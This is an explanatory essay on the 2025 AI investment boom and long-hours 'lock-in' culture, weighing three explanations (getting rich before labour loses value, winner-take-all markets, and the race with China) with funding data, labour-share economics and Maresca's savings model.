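# Three explanations of the AI industry's 2025 "lock-in": personal wealth, winner-take-all markets and the race with China

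## The AI boom of 2025 and what "lock-in" meant

The AI boom of 2025 was a surge of money, labour and political attention toward companies that develop artificial intelligence, most of them American and many in or near San Francisco. AI companies raised about half of the world's venture capital that year. Some start-ups told applicants to expect to work 70 hours or more a week, and the head of one AI company bought a full-page newspaper advertisement urging the new American president to win the "AI War". People gave three main reasons for the hurry. Workers wanted to get rich before AI made their labour worth little, companies expected one or a few of them to take the whole market, and Americans feared that China would reach advanced AI first.

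All three reasons refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The term has no agreed definition, so competitors in a "race to AGI" have no common finishing line. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets the threshold at AI that outperforms humans in most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Zhengdong Wang, an AI researcher in London, expects engineers to build a machine that people agree to call AGI before they agree on a definition, as jdahl reports in *AI's Reluctant Believer*.

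The companies closest to it are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. They mostly keep their models' parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) private and sell access over the internet. Several Chinese companies instead publish their models' parameters so that anyone can download and run the models. These are called open-weight models.

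### Where the money went

Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, and HumanX, a conference organiser, counted $211 billion of venture capital for AI companies in 2025. That was 85% more than in 2024, according to The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025*. Companies in the San Francisco Bay Area received 60% of the money in 22% of the deals.

Rounds of $100 million or more made up 77% of AI funding, up from 67% a year earlier, and went to 233 companies, as TechBriefly (2026) reported from the same data. Developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, took 40%. Five companies raised more than $5 billion each: OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, the data-labelling firm Scale AI, and Project Prometheus, a start-up that Jeff Bezos co-leads. Their combined $84 billion was about a fifth of all venture capital invested worldwide in 2025, according to TechRound,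 which cites Crunchbase.

Estimates of AI's share of venture funding depend on which companies count as AI companies. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts the share at only a little more than a quarter for the year, though it also shows a steep rise, from 7% in 2023 and 15% in 2024. Venture capital is only part of AI investment. Total corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions' *Stanford AI Index 2026* gives the report's total as $581.7 billion, of which $344.7 billion was private investment.

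The concentration increased in 2026. AI companies took more than 70% of venture capital in the second quarter, and Anthropic alone raised $65 billion, close to a third of the world total, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Investors would have concentrated their money this way if they expected a few winners, but also if they had merely noticed that training a frontier model costs billions, so we cannot infer what they believed from the pattern of funding alone.

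### How long people worked

The working culture of the boom was known as "996", which means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours in all. Chinese technology companies made the schedule famous in the 2010s, and China's top court and labour ministry declared it illegal in 2021. By the summer of 2025 American start-ups were using the term for themselves. The evidence that people at these start-ups actually worked such hours varies in quality, so it helps to consider spending data, workers' testimony and founders' advertising separately.

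The best measurement comes from an economist at Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards. In *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays*, Kharazian (2025) calculated what share of restaurant, delivery and takeout purchases by employees of San Francisco businesses fell in each hour of the week, then compared January to August 2025 with the same months of 2024. Using shares removes the effect of general growth in card use. The share for Saturday rose sharply between about noon and midnight, while the differences on other days were small and often negative. No earlier year showed a similar rise. In New York the rise was about a quarter as large and came mostly after 8 p.m., which looks more like late dinners than Saturday work.

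This is good evidence that something changed before most of the online talk about 996, which peaked in September. It is weaker evidence about hours, because someone who bought dinner on a Saturday may have worked twelve hours or only an afternoon, and a company that began paying for weekend meals would produce the same receipts as one that began requiring weekend work. Ramp's customers also tend to be firms that are keen on new technology. On the KQED radio programme *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*, Kharazian estimated from the same receipts that "maybe" 40,000 to 60,000 more people in San Francisco were working weekends.

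The Saturday rise in the Ramp data appeared across industries, not only in software, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation that depends on beliefs about AGI. Kharazian thinks other fast-growing companies had adopted the culture of technology firms. The rise was also local to San Francisco, and Kharazian saw no comparable change in Seattle or Miami. On the same programme, Carolyn Chen, a Berkeley professor who studies work and religion in Silicon Valley, attributed the more intense work culture partly to the mass layoffs that began around 2023. Frightened employees do work longer, but the layoffs were not confined to San Francisco, so fear of dismissal is probably not the whole explanation.

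The only evidence on working hours at the frontier labs themselves is people's own estimates. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) reports that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Some joked about a "0-0-2" schedule, midnight to midnight with a two-hour break at the weekend. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) adds that such hours seemed limited to a small circle of highly sought-after experts, some with seven-figure pay. In August 2026 TechSpot summarised BBC interviews in which some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described periods of working more than 90 hours a week that could last for weeks. One former OpenAI employee had worked at least 70 hours in most weeks, and had since moved to a start-up where 50 to 60 was usual. The longest hours came in bursts before a release.

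Founders also announced long hours at their own companies. *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed "996" model* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Rilla, an AI start-up, told people not to apply unless they were excited about working roughly 70 hours a week in person. Rilla's listing was for New York, however, where the Ramp data show little change. *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025) collects more cases. Cognition, which makes an AI programming tool, expected more than 80 hours a week. The chief executive of the advertising start-up Icon boasted of hiring only engineers "with no life". Lovable, another maker of programming tools, asked for long hours "with AGI timelines approaching".

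Such statements are partly advertisements. A founder who posts a photograph of a full office at midnight is telling investors that the team is serious and discouraging applicants who want their evenings free. Language Log's *Charlie Hustle in the AI industry* (2025) reprints a passage from Lora Kelley's New York Times report on the trend, in which she wrote that 996 was a way to get ahead "or at least to signal" seriousness to others. On KQED, Kelley said that a lot of it was posturing, and cited insecurity after the layoffs and the wish to get in on a gold rush as motives.

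Long hours in Silicon Valley are much older than the AI boom. Chen pointed to Tom Wolfe's 1983 portrait of Intel founder Robert Noyce as a man who had built something closer to a congregation than a company. A retired engineer wrote to Orosz that her generation had done the same with computers in the 1970s, and had even stored beer in the cooling system. The explanations therefore need to account for why an existing habit intensified in one city in one year. People in the industry were also imitating China, but staff at DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose model alarmed American competitors in early 2025, do not work overtime, Fortune (2026) reported.

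### The two meanings of "lock-in"

In slang, to "lock in" is to enter a state of deep focus. Merriam-Webster's *lock in* traces this use online to at least the 2000s and links its popularity to sport and video game streamers. By August 2024 it was common enough for Know Your Meme to publish a guide, *What Does It Mean To 'Lock In'* (2024). A year later the "Great Lock In", a challenge to pursue personal goals from 1 September to the end of the year, spread on social media. Fast Company Middle East's *What is 'The Great Lock In'* (2025) describes it as a self-improvement trend among the young, with no particular connection to AI. The AI start-ups of 2025 did not invent the phrase, though it suits them very well.

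The noun has an older meaning. Dictionary.com dates *lock-in* to the second half of the 1960s, and one of its example sentences shows how economists use it. Sales of existing American homes fell in 2024 to their lowest level since 1995, largely because of "mortgage rate lock-in": owners stayed put because moving would have meant giving up cheap old loans. A low interest rate in an earlier year kept affecting behaviour long after conditions had changed. Researchers who study the long-term future use the word on a larger scale. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a founder of Formation Research, which works on the subject, traces the idea of AI lock-in to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005. Below, "locking in" means the effort, and "lock-in" means a state in which an early outcome, such as a dominant company or a distribution of wealth, becomes very hard to reverse.

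Effort can lead to entrenchment, but only if several conditions favour the leader. Suppose the staff of one lab work 80 hours a week and so reach some level of capability a few months before their rivals. If AI at that level can do AI research, the lab can use its model to help develop the next one and extend its lead. According to The Information, many researchers believe that the first lab to reach this point will achieve "takeoff" and become very difficult to catch. RAND, the American research organisation, describes a slower, economic route. A country or bloc with better AI deploys it more widely, earns more from it, and reinvests the proceeds in still better AI, until its competitors can no longer catch up through policy or competition. RAND calls the result a "decisive economic advantage", though under some conditions in RAND's model the competitors converge instead.

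The argument fails if any of these assumptions is wrong. If every lab works 80 hours a week, none of them gains the few months. A lead can also shrink, as Orosz shows with Magic, a start-up that raised $515 million and said its model could take in 100 million tokens (word fragments) of text at once, about a thousand times what most models could handle. A year later, Google's and Anthropic's models had cut that lead to between 50 and 100 times, and Magic still had no public product. Magic's trouble does not refute the theory of takeoff, which concerns a kind of AI that Magic did not have. But ordinary competition shrinks leads in this way, and anyone who predicts entrenchment needs to explain why the next lead would last.

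### Three accounts of the race

Different people argued for the three reasons for the hurry, mostly separately and about different actors. The reasons are easy to confuse because the same fact can support all three. An engineer at an AI start-up may work 80 hours a week because her shares could make her rich. Her chief executive may demand those hours because he expects the slower company to fail. Either may tell a reporter that America has to beat China. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* makes part of this distinction by separating people who race to beat the competition from those who race to make money as fast as they can.

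The wealth account holds that people raced to acquire capital because they expected AI to make their labour worth little, leaving those who owned nothing in a "permanent underclass". Sheridan Clayborne, a young man in the San Francisco start-up scene, spoke of "the last chance to build generational wealth" in a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. The fear was common enough for the writer Jasmine Sun to make it the subject of a New York Times essay, which drew on more than 50 interviews, as she explains in jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*. The account would explain why individuals chose start-ups over safer jobs and accepted the long hours. But greed explains the same choices without any theory about the future of work. Orosz asks whether the reader would work 80-hour weeks for one to three years in return for $10 million, and supposes that most people obviously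 would. They would do so even if they expected human labour to keep its value.

The market explanation is that companies raced because they expected one or a few of them to take most of the profit. Orosz writes that founders pushed their staff because many in the industry believed AGI would mean "game over" for most companies and fix the winners' position from then on, though Orosz does not believe this. If executives did believe it, behaviour that looks reckless was reasonable, such as raising tens of billions of dollars before making a profit, or offering one researcher $250 million over four years, as Meta reportedly did, according to Schneier in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. The prospect of taking most of the industry's profit would justify almost any expense that raised the chance of winning. But companies also spend heavily in markets that end up with many sellers, so heavy spending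 is not enough to show that executives held this belief.

The China account is about states, and about companies when they act for national reasons. On this view, American firms and officials raced because they feared that China would reach advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage, and that the free world's survival is at stake. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, uses the related idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" in his *2025 letter* to make sense of the Biden administration's 2022 limits on semiconductor exports to China. If the contest will be over in a few years, it hardly matters that the limits push Chinese companies to develop their own chips.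 Wang doubts the premise, because Chinese labs are close enough behind to follow soon after any American breakthrough.

Companies cited China as well. The newspaper advertisement about the "AI War" came from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies promoted the story of a race because it served their interests. The investment figures give some reason to consider the state's motives separately from the companies'. According to Stanford HAI, American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, about 23 times as much as private investors in China. The American government's AI contracts and grants totalled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Washington could help or hinder the companies, through export rules for instance, but the money for the race was overwhelmingly private.

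## The argument for getting rich before human work loses its value

Sun (2026) writes in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* that the word "underclass" came into wide use in the United States in the 1960s as a name for the factory workers left behind by post-war automation. The phrase "permanent underclass" is newer and refers to the belief that once AI and robots replace human labour, everyone will stay in the class they are in at the time. Much of this spread as jokes. The New Yorker quotes one person on X who gave readers two years to start a podcast, and another who advised them to "ship slop asap". The blogger Scott Alexander, who dismisses the idea, notes in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that the people spreading it were well-off people in Silicon Valley who worried that they were not well-off enough.

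The jokes rest on an argument with four premises:

- AI will be able to do nearly all the work that now earns people a wage.
- The income from that work will go to the owners of capital, meaning data centres, robots and shares in the firms that run them.
- People who own little at that point will have no way to earn a fortune later.
- Governments will keep enforcing property rights and will not redistribute much.

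If all four hold, a dollar acquired now is worth far more than its ordinary return, because it also improves its owner's place in a distribution of wealth that will soon stop changing.

The blogger L Rudolf L made an influential version of the argument in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). L Rudolf L observes that it is currently surprisingly hard to buy talent with money. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX beat it easily. Talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to judge, and often attached to their own projects. AI removes these obstacles, since anyone who can pay for the computing can run as many copies of the best AI researcher as they like. People with money could then get results more reliably than ever, while people without it would lose the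 main thing they have to bargain with. Although many readers discussed the essay as financial advice, L Rudolf L did not conclude that they should get rich. L Rudolf L discouraged them from taking jobs in quantitative finance at the end of the essay, and explained in a later note that the main concern was that institutions would lose their reasons to care about people.

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once AI makes capital a true substitute for labour. They argue that approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are richest when that happens,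 or to their heirs, unless governments worldwide tax capital heavily and progressively.

### Why the labour share could fall towards zero

Economists divide national income into a labour share, which workers receive as pay, and a capital share, which goes to owners. The labour share has stayed near 60% through all the automation since the Industrial Revolution. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, treats this stability as a great surprise. Whether it lasts depends on how easily capital can replace labour. The usual way to express this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

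Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch between the two. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about σ% more capital per worker. In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, which is the output that one more unit of it adds. It follows that:

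capital income ÷ labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the owners' share falls as capital per worker grows. For example, a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, while hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. When σ is 1, the shares don't change. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so if capital keeps growing faster than labour, the owners' share keeps rising and the labour share tends towards zero.

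Suppose workers start with 60% of income and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. If σ is 2, the ratio of capital income to labour income rises tenfold and the labour share falls to 13%. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls to a hundredth of its initial value and the labour share rises above 99%.

Trammell illustrates low elasticity with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. If they keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises, and the benefit goes to the people who drink it. The evidence suggests capital has behaved this way so far. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital was not highly substitutable for labour in the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

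The wealth account therefore predicts a break with all previous experience. Trammell and Patel expect this break because earlier machines always needed people somewhere in the process, and a sufficiently capable robot would not. The old estimates cannot rule this out, because economists had no such robots to study. But the estimates show how much automation an economy can absorb without such a break. Trammell and Patel think that if people remained indispensable for even some important goods and services, demand for human labour would soar and the labour share might rise.

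### Poverty, position and power

Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. Suppose output per worker is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. If output per worker grows tenfold while their share drops to 10%, they receive 100, about two thirds more than before. Owners gain far more, with their income rising from 40 to 900. In the example above with σ at 2, the hundredfold increase in capital multiplied output per worker by about 21 and wages by 4.6, even as the labour share fell to 13%.

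Wages can still fall if the technology itself changes, because no employer will pay a person much more than the cost of a machine that does the job equally well. If that cost drops below what a person needs to live on, the wage for that job will too. People might then earn a living only from work that customers want a human to do. Trammell and Patel allow that such work could pay very well, and they define "full automation" to be compatible with high wages.

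The fear of the permanent underclass combines fears about absolute poverty, relative position and political power, which are not equally well founded. The fear of lasting absolute poverty is the hardest to defend if AI makes the world as rich as the argument assumes. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, sixteen doublings of that wealth would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Alexander jokes that the reader's worst case is to own a terraformed moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Such gifts would not help someone who loses a job before the growth arrives, or whom the donors overlook. Sun likes to quote the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey's remark that economists admit technology causes trouble in the short run, but "the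 short run can be a lifetime". *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that people who reach the transition with few savings might be unable to support themselves after it.

The fear about relative position is better founded. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell puts it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the figure for incomes would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The real figure would probably be even higher, because people own different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which AI does not make more productive. They own 1% of the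 public company shares held by American households, while the richest 1% of households own 54%, and ownership of AI start-ups is even more concentrated.

Trammell and Patel advise readers who care about their place in the future distribution of wealth to join or start private AI firms and take unusual risks. They argue that most who do so will go bust, but that these readers have no other hope of catching up. The advice does not apply to readers who care only about how well they will live.

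People could lose political power even if everyone were comfortable. Sun reports that Amodei told Axios democracy depends on the average person having leverage "through creating economic value". L Rudolf L argues that since the Industrial Revolution, states have needed educated workers and prosperous consumers to compete with one another, and workers could strike if the state ignored them. AI that replaces labour would remove both pressures. Autor and Thompson (2026) conclude in *Beyond Job Displacement* that if human expertise had no market value, the central problem would be keeping democracy stable without a labour market that spreads income widely.

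Trammell and Patel are less worried. They suggest that people can hold power through their ability to destroy as well as to produce, and that the ability to destroy may stay widespread. One commenter replied that biological weapons, their example, endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. That seems right to me, since viruses infect people and not machines, so the political fear mostly remains. But personal wealth is a poor remedy for it, because a few million dollars in shares would not restore anyone's leverage over a government that no longer needs workers. Of the three fears, only the one about relative position gives an ordinary engineer a strong reason to get rich quickly.

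### Maresca's model of the rush to save

How much would people be willing to sacrifice for a better position? Caleb Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, worked it out with a standard growth model and one new assumption. In the model, AI arrives at an unknown date and takes over all human labour at once. The wages that people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's control depends on how wealthy it is on that date:

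household's AI labour = (k/K)^λ ÷ the average of (k/K)^λ over all households

Here k is the household's capital, K is average capital, and λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had given each one a robot to replace its earnings. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. If λ is very large, the richest households get nearly all of it.

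In the model, the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can gain a larger share only at the expense of others. An extra dollar of capital earns its ordinary return plus a premium, because it increases the household's claim on AI labour. The premium rises with λ, with the chance that AI arrives in the coming year, and with the total value of AI wages after it arrives. Bonds do not count towards the claim, so lenders forgo the premium. They want higher interest to compensate, which pushes interest rates well above the return on productive capital.

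Maresca took the likely arrival dates from two sources, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus, and assumed that productivity growth would jump from 1.8% to 30% a year once the AI arrived. These are the interest rates in the first year:

| Forecast of AI's arrival | λ | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
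| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes from the step between 0 and 1, where wealth begins to matter for control of AI. Making wealth matter more after that adds little. One-year rates are higher under the Metaculus forecast because it gives more weight to the next few years.

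The households in the model are identical, so they all save more and none of them gets ahead. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they agreed to save less, but each has a reason to break the agreement. Households begin by saving about 80% of output. With λ at 0, they would instead spend more than they produce for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be rich later.

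Maresca admits that a savings rate of 80% is extreme and that real households would respond less. A deeper limitation is that the model assumes wealth would turn into control of AI labour, which is the premise most in need of support. Maresca does not explain whether this would happen through markets or politics. The model also exaggerates the competition for AI labour by fixing its supply, although companies can build more data centres. It is best read as a measure of how strong the incentive to save would be for someone who already believed the argument. The model also assumes that every household shares the beliefs of AI forecasters. If only tens of thousands of people in one city held those beliefs, they might change their own lives completely without moving national interest rates.

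Households in the model compete by consuming less and cannot choose to work longer. But the same incentive would apply to anything that raises a person's wealth before the deadline, including taking a second job or working 80-hour weeks in return for shares.

### Will people still have paid work?

Optimists mostly dispute the premise that AI will replace labour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for building AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. On jasmi.news, Sun replies that the same product can do both. An image generator helps a senior designer try out brand ideas, and it replaces the junior designer who used to illustrate the company's blog. A coding agent lets a growing start-up build more with its current engineers and keep hiring, while a shrinking software firm uses the same agent to replace half its engineers. Customers decide how to use the products, so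 OpenAI cannot promise that they will only assist people.

A second objection is based on the Jevons paradox, in which people may buy so much more of something when it gets cheaper that total spending on it rises. David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used it to argue against the underclass theory, saying that cheaper software increases demand for software and so creates more work for programmers. Sun accepts that demand will grow but doubts that people will be needed to meet it. When she wrote, coding agents were better than junior engineers but not senior ones, and demand for the two groups was moving in opposite directions. She adds that a handful of very rich people cannot consume as much as a large middle class, so demand may weaken if the gains go to a few.

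Trammell and Patel use the Jevons paradox to support the pessimistic conclusion. If cheap robots stay useful as they multiply, total spending on robots rises and the gains go to their owners. Under the paradox, spending grows on whatever becomes cheaper, which leaves open whether people will still pay for human work.

I think the most serious objection is that people will still want some services from other people. Imas expects spending to shift towards a "relational sector" of teachers, carers, coaches and others whose customers value the human presence. In terms of the production function, this amounts to claiming that σ stays below 1 for an important part of the economy, which would be enough to protect the labour share. The columnist Ezra Klein cited his own experience as an example, saying that talking to chatbots had given him more to discuss with his doctor, therapist and editor.

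Sun, by contrast, stopped seeing her therapist when the price doubled and talked to Claude instead. She notes that many people, including rich ones, prefer driverless taxis to human drivers and Netflix to the theatre. She also fears that pay in care work will fall if everyone who loses an office job moves into it. San Francisco may be an early example, since thousands of service workers commute in each day to make salads and clean offices for technology workers. Both accounts are anecdotes, and they differ mainly because Klein could afford the therapist. More people would be in his position if AI made most people much richer, and more would be in Sun's if it made only a few people richer. Demand for human services therefore depends partly on who receives the income, which the argument was supposed to predict.

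Gains from AI could also go mainly to owners and a few specialists without AI replacing everyone. A Financial Times column, which Al Bayan republished in Arabic in August 2026, cites work by Autor and Thompson, according to which automation raises wages when it takes over the parts of a job that need little expertise and lowers them when it takes over the expert parts. The column also cites a study of patents from the early 2000s, in which workers received 30 cents of each dollar of value that a new invention added, and most of that went to employees who were already well paid. Someone who expected AI to concentrate gains in this way, but not to replace everyone, would still want shares but would have less reason to think this was the last chance to get them.

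### Could people still rise later?

An underclass is permanent only if people who own little cannot climb out of it. At present they can, by earning a high salary and investing part of it. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, describe the class of people who have done this, for which Milanović coined the word "homoploutia". They are in the top tenth of Americans by labour income, capital income and total income. About 3% of Americans qualify, and the proportion has risen since the early 1980s. In Mexico it is below 1%, and the rich there mostly do not work for a wage. Milanović and Gilman observe that managers became capitalists, rather than taking power from them as many people in the twentieth century expected. They expect AI to test this combination of high pay and ownership. If AI takes over the best-paid jobs, the salaries that pay for the investments disappear.

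Starting a company is the other common way to get rich. Founders and early employees of new firms can still become richer than people with older fortunes, but Trammell expects this to end when the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. L Rudolf L imagines venture capital funds directly financing hundreds of AI-run start-ups, with no human founder to share the proceeds. Trammell and Patel add that wars and spendthrift heirs have broken up great fortunes in the past. AI might end this too, by making the world more stable and helping the rich control how their descendants use the money.

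This argument applies to a fully automated economy, and it justifies the urgency of 2025 only if the chance to get rich will end soon. L Rudolf L concedes that AI had so far made it easier to start a company, because a small team could do more without hiring. As long as that continues, the period before full automation offers unusual opportunity, and someone who missed the boom of 2025 could still profit from a later one.

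Americans do not move freely between classes even now. Milanović and Gilman say that the growth of their 3% closely tracked a fall in mobility between generations. In *Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality*, however, Wodtke, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that overall movement between classes was largely stable among Americans born between 1945 and 1990. It fell among people from the upper and lower classes and rose among those from the middle. A frozen class structure would therefore be the greatest change for the middle, where most people who might save their way into wealth begin.

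### Would money still matter, and would the law protect it?

Elon Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that money would not matter by 2036, because people want money only for goods and services, and robots would produce more of both than anyone could consume. If he is right, nobody needs to hurry to get rich. But a society with the technology to make everyone rich might not share what it produces. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla answered that Musk's prediction would come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

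Musk's view also faces an economic objection. However large output becomes, it will still be finite, so there must be some way to determine who gets what. L Rudolf L expects prices to keep doing this, because they carry information that many separate buyers and sellers need. Some things also stay scarce however many robots there are. Trammell and Patel give the example of the world's most beautiful beach, whose price very rich people could bid up without limit. Food and medicine may become almost free while the beach and influence over governments remain expensive. People who care about their relative position would also still have a use for money.

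If politics decides who shares in the abundance, redistribution is the most direct answer to the case for accumulating private wealth. AI company leaders have often proposed it. In 2021 Altman suggested taxing land and the shares of AI companies, and warned that most people would otherwise end up worse off. In April 2026 OpenAI published proposals that included a public fund to give every citizen a stake in AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Sun that whether an underclass emerges is "basically a societal choice". But OpenAI would not name any legislation it supported, and Clark said that lobbying for such measures comes at the end of a very long chain of work.

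L Rudolf L doubts that governments will choose equality, and cites Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, a history in which large reductions in inequality have come only from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Trammell and Patel think AI would make redistribution easier in one respect. Governments let people keep much of what they earn partly so that they will work hard, and that reason disappears when machines do the work. But Trammell and Patel also point out that capital can move abroad. At an interest rate of 5%, investors who put all their new money into a low-tax country need about a decade to build up twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one. At 100%, which very fast growth might bring, they need a year. Governments would have to coordinate their taxes on capital or lose it, and a country that refused to join could soon become too rich for the others to punish.

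The remaining premise is that property will protect its owners, which Fernando Borretti disputes in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, arguing that billionaires will end up as powerless as everyone else. He pictures a pyramid with AIs and robots at the base doing all the work, the state at the top with its monopoly on force, and between them a thin layer of shareholders who do nothing that either of the others needs. In a serious war the state would want the shareholders' factories, and it could take them without losing any production, since the same machines would go on working for a new owner. Borretti concedes that states that respect property do better today, but only because people work less hard when they expect the state to rob them, which would not be true of machines. Competition between states would then push the remaining humans out of government too, because a state that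 waits for human decisions would lose to one that does not.

*Against the permanent underclass* reaches a similar conclusion from Roman history. Rich senators used slave labour to undercut free farmers and bought up their land. Later emperors tied many farm workers to the estates by law, which produced something very like a permanent underclass. But the senators had come to depend on soldiers who were not their own, and by the eighth century they were no longer the ruling class anywhere in the former western empire. The analogy works well for the rich as a class but poorly for any one rich person, because the process took centuries and many generations of senators lived and died rich in the meantime. Someone planning for the next forty years might happily accept the same bargain. AI could make the equivalent process much faster, but that claim rests on the theory of AI, not on Roman history.

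Borretti's case also depends on the state being independent of the rich, which he acknowledges critics will dispute. Even if he is right, his argument may not change what a self-interested person should do. Shares are worthless in a future where machines rule everyone, but so is anything else a person might have acquired instead. If property has a one in four chance of surviving, the expected benefit of owning it falls to a quarter, which may still justify several years of long hours. The calculation changes only if getting rich makes things worse. A new regime might target the wealthy first, as the Roman general Sulla did when he seized the estates of senators who had backed his enemies. People who get rich by building advanced AI may also bring Borretti's future closer, and so help make their own shares worthless.

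## Did AI workers act on that argument?

The fullest account of what AI workers believed is Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay of 30 April 2026. Sun lives in San Francisco, used to work in the technology industry, and has many friends in AI. For a side project that led to the essay, she interviewed researchers at frontier labs for an hour each, off the record. She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old getting Bs at school. She recalled on the 80,000 Hours podcast that most of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea.

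Some of Sun's interviewees linked this gloom to people's career choices. Steven Adler, who used to work on OpenAI's safety team, told Sun that people feel "there are not that many opportunities to make money in the future", and may therefore build technology they find distasteful. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder who had dropped out of Stanford, said his peers feared that some future model would take over all software, after which nobody could start a software company.

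Interviews like these can show that the belief existed and that some people gave it as a reason for what they did, but not how common it was. Sun chose whom to approach, often through her own social circle, and the more than 50 people she interviewed for the essay included economists and policy experts as well as AI researchers. People in the industry were gloomier in private and became optimists once she turned on the microphone, which suggests that the gloom was sincere. If they were using it to advertise their products, one would expect the reverse.

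Sun calls the permanent underclass "an edgy joke" in many ways, and she told Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* that she did not think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believed in it. Most of her contacts in AI believed the milder claim that AI would by default increase inequality and make it harder to move up. But she also had many conversations with young workers who had looked for jobs at AI labs specifically because they feared ending up in a permanent underclass.

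People who joked about the underclass may still have half believed in it. *The Permanent Grind Class*, an essay by a Silicon Valley resident, reports that the subject usually came up as a joke, but that the person joking turned out to have recently started working harder than ever. Even a small chance of an underclass was reason enough for these people. But the essay also suggests that ambitious people in Silicon Valley have always overworked, and that the underclass is just a new way to explain it. If so, they might sincerely hold the belief but would have worked just as hard without it.

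The same essay reports that the writer's friends thought they needed at least about $10 million to escape. One said more than $20 million, because a private school that teaches with AI charges over $75,000 a year. Another said $50 million, so that siblings and parents could each have a home. At a return of 3% above inflation, $10 million yields $300,000 a year indefinitely. Someone who feared only a layoff would need far less, perhaps a year or two of living costs. But the sums also do not look like careful preparation for a world without wages. Thirteen years at that school cost about $1 million per child, which is too little to explain the step from $10 million to $20 million. No fixed sum would be safe for people who worried about their wealth relative to others.

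### What employees did with their shares

People who expect AI to destroy the value of labour have a good reason to own shares in AI companies, because the shares should rise if wages disappear, but they have no reason to own shares in only one company. An OpenAI employee whose savings are all in OpenAI shares does well if OpenAI wins, but could lose both job and savings if Anthropic or Google wins. Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about young employees of AI companies, whose salary, career and shares all depend on the same market. It quotes an adviser who said that employees had begun to worry about a "winner-take-all situation" between OpenAI and Anthropic. An employee who took the wealth explanation seriously would therefore sell some of their employer's shares and buy shares in other AI companies.

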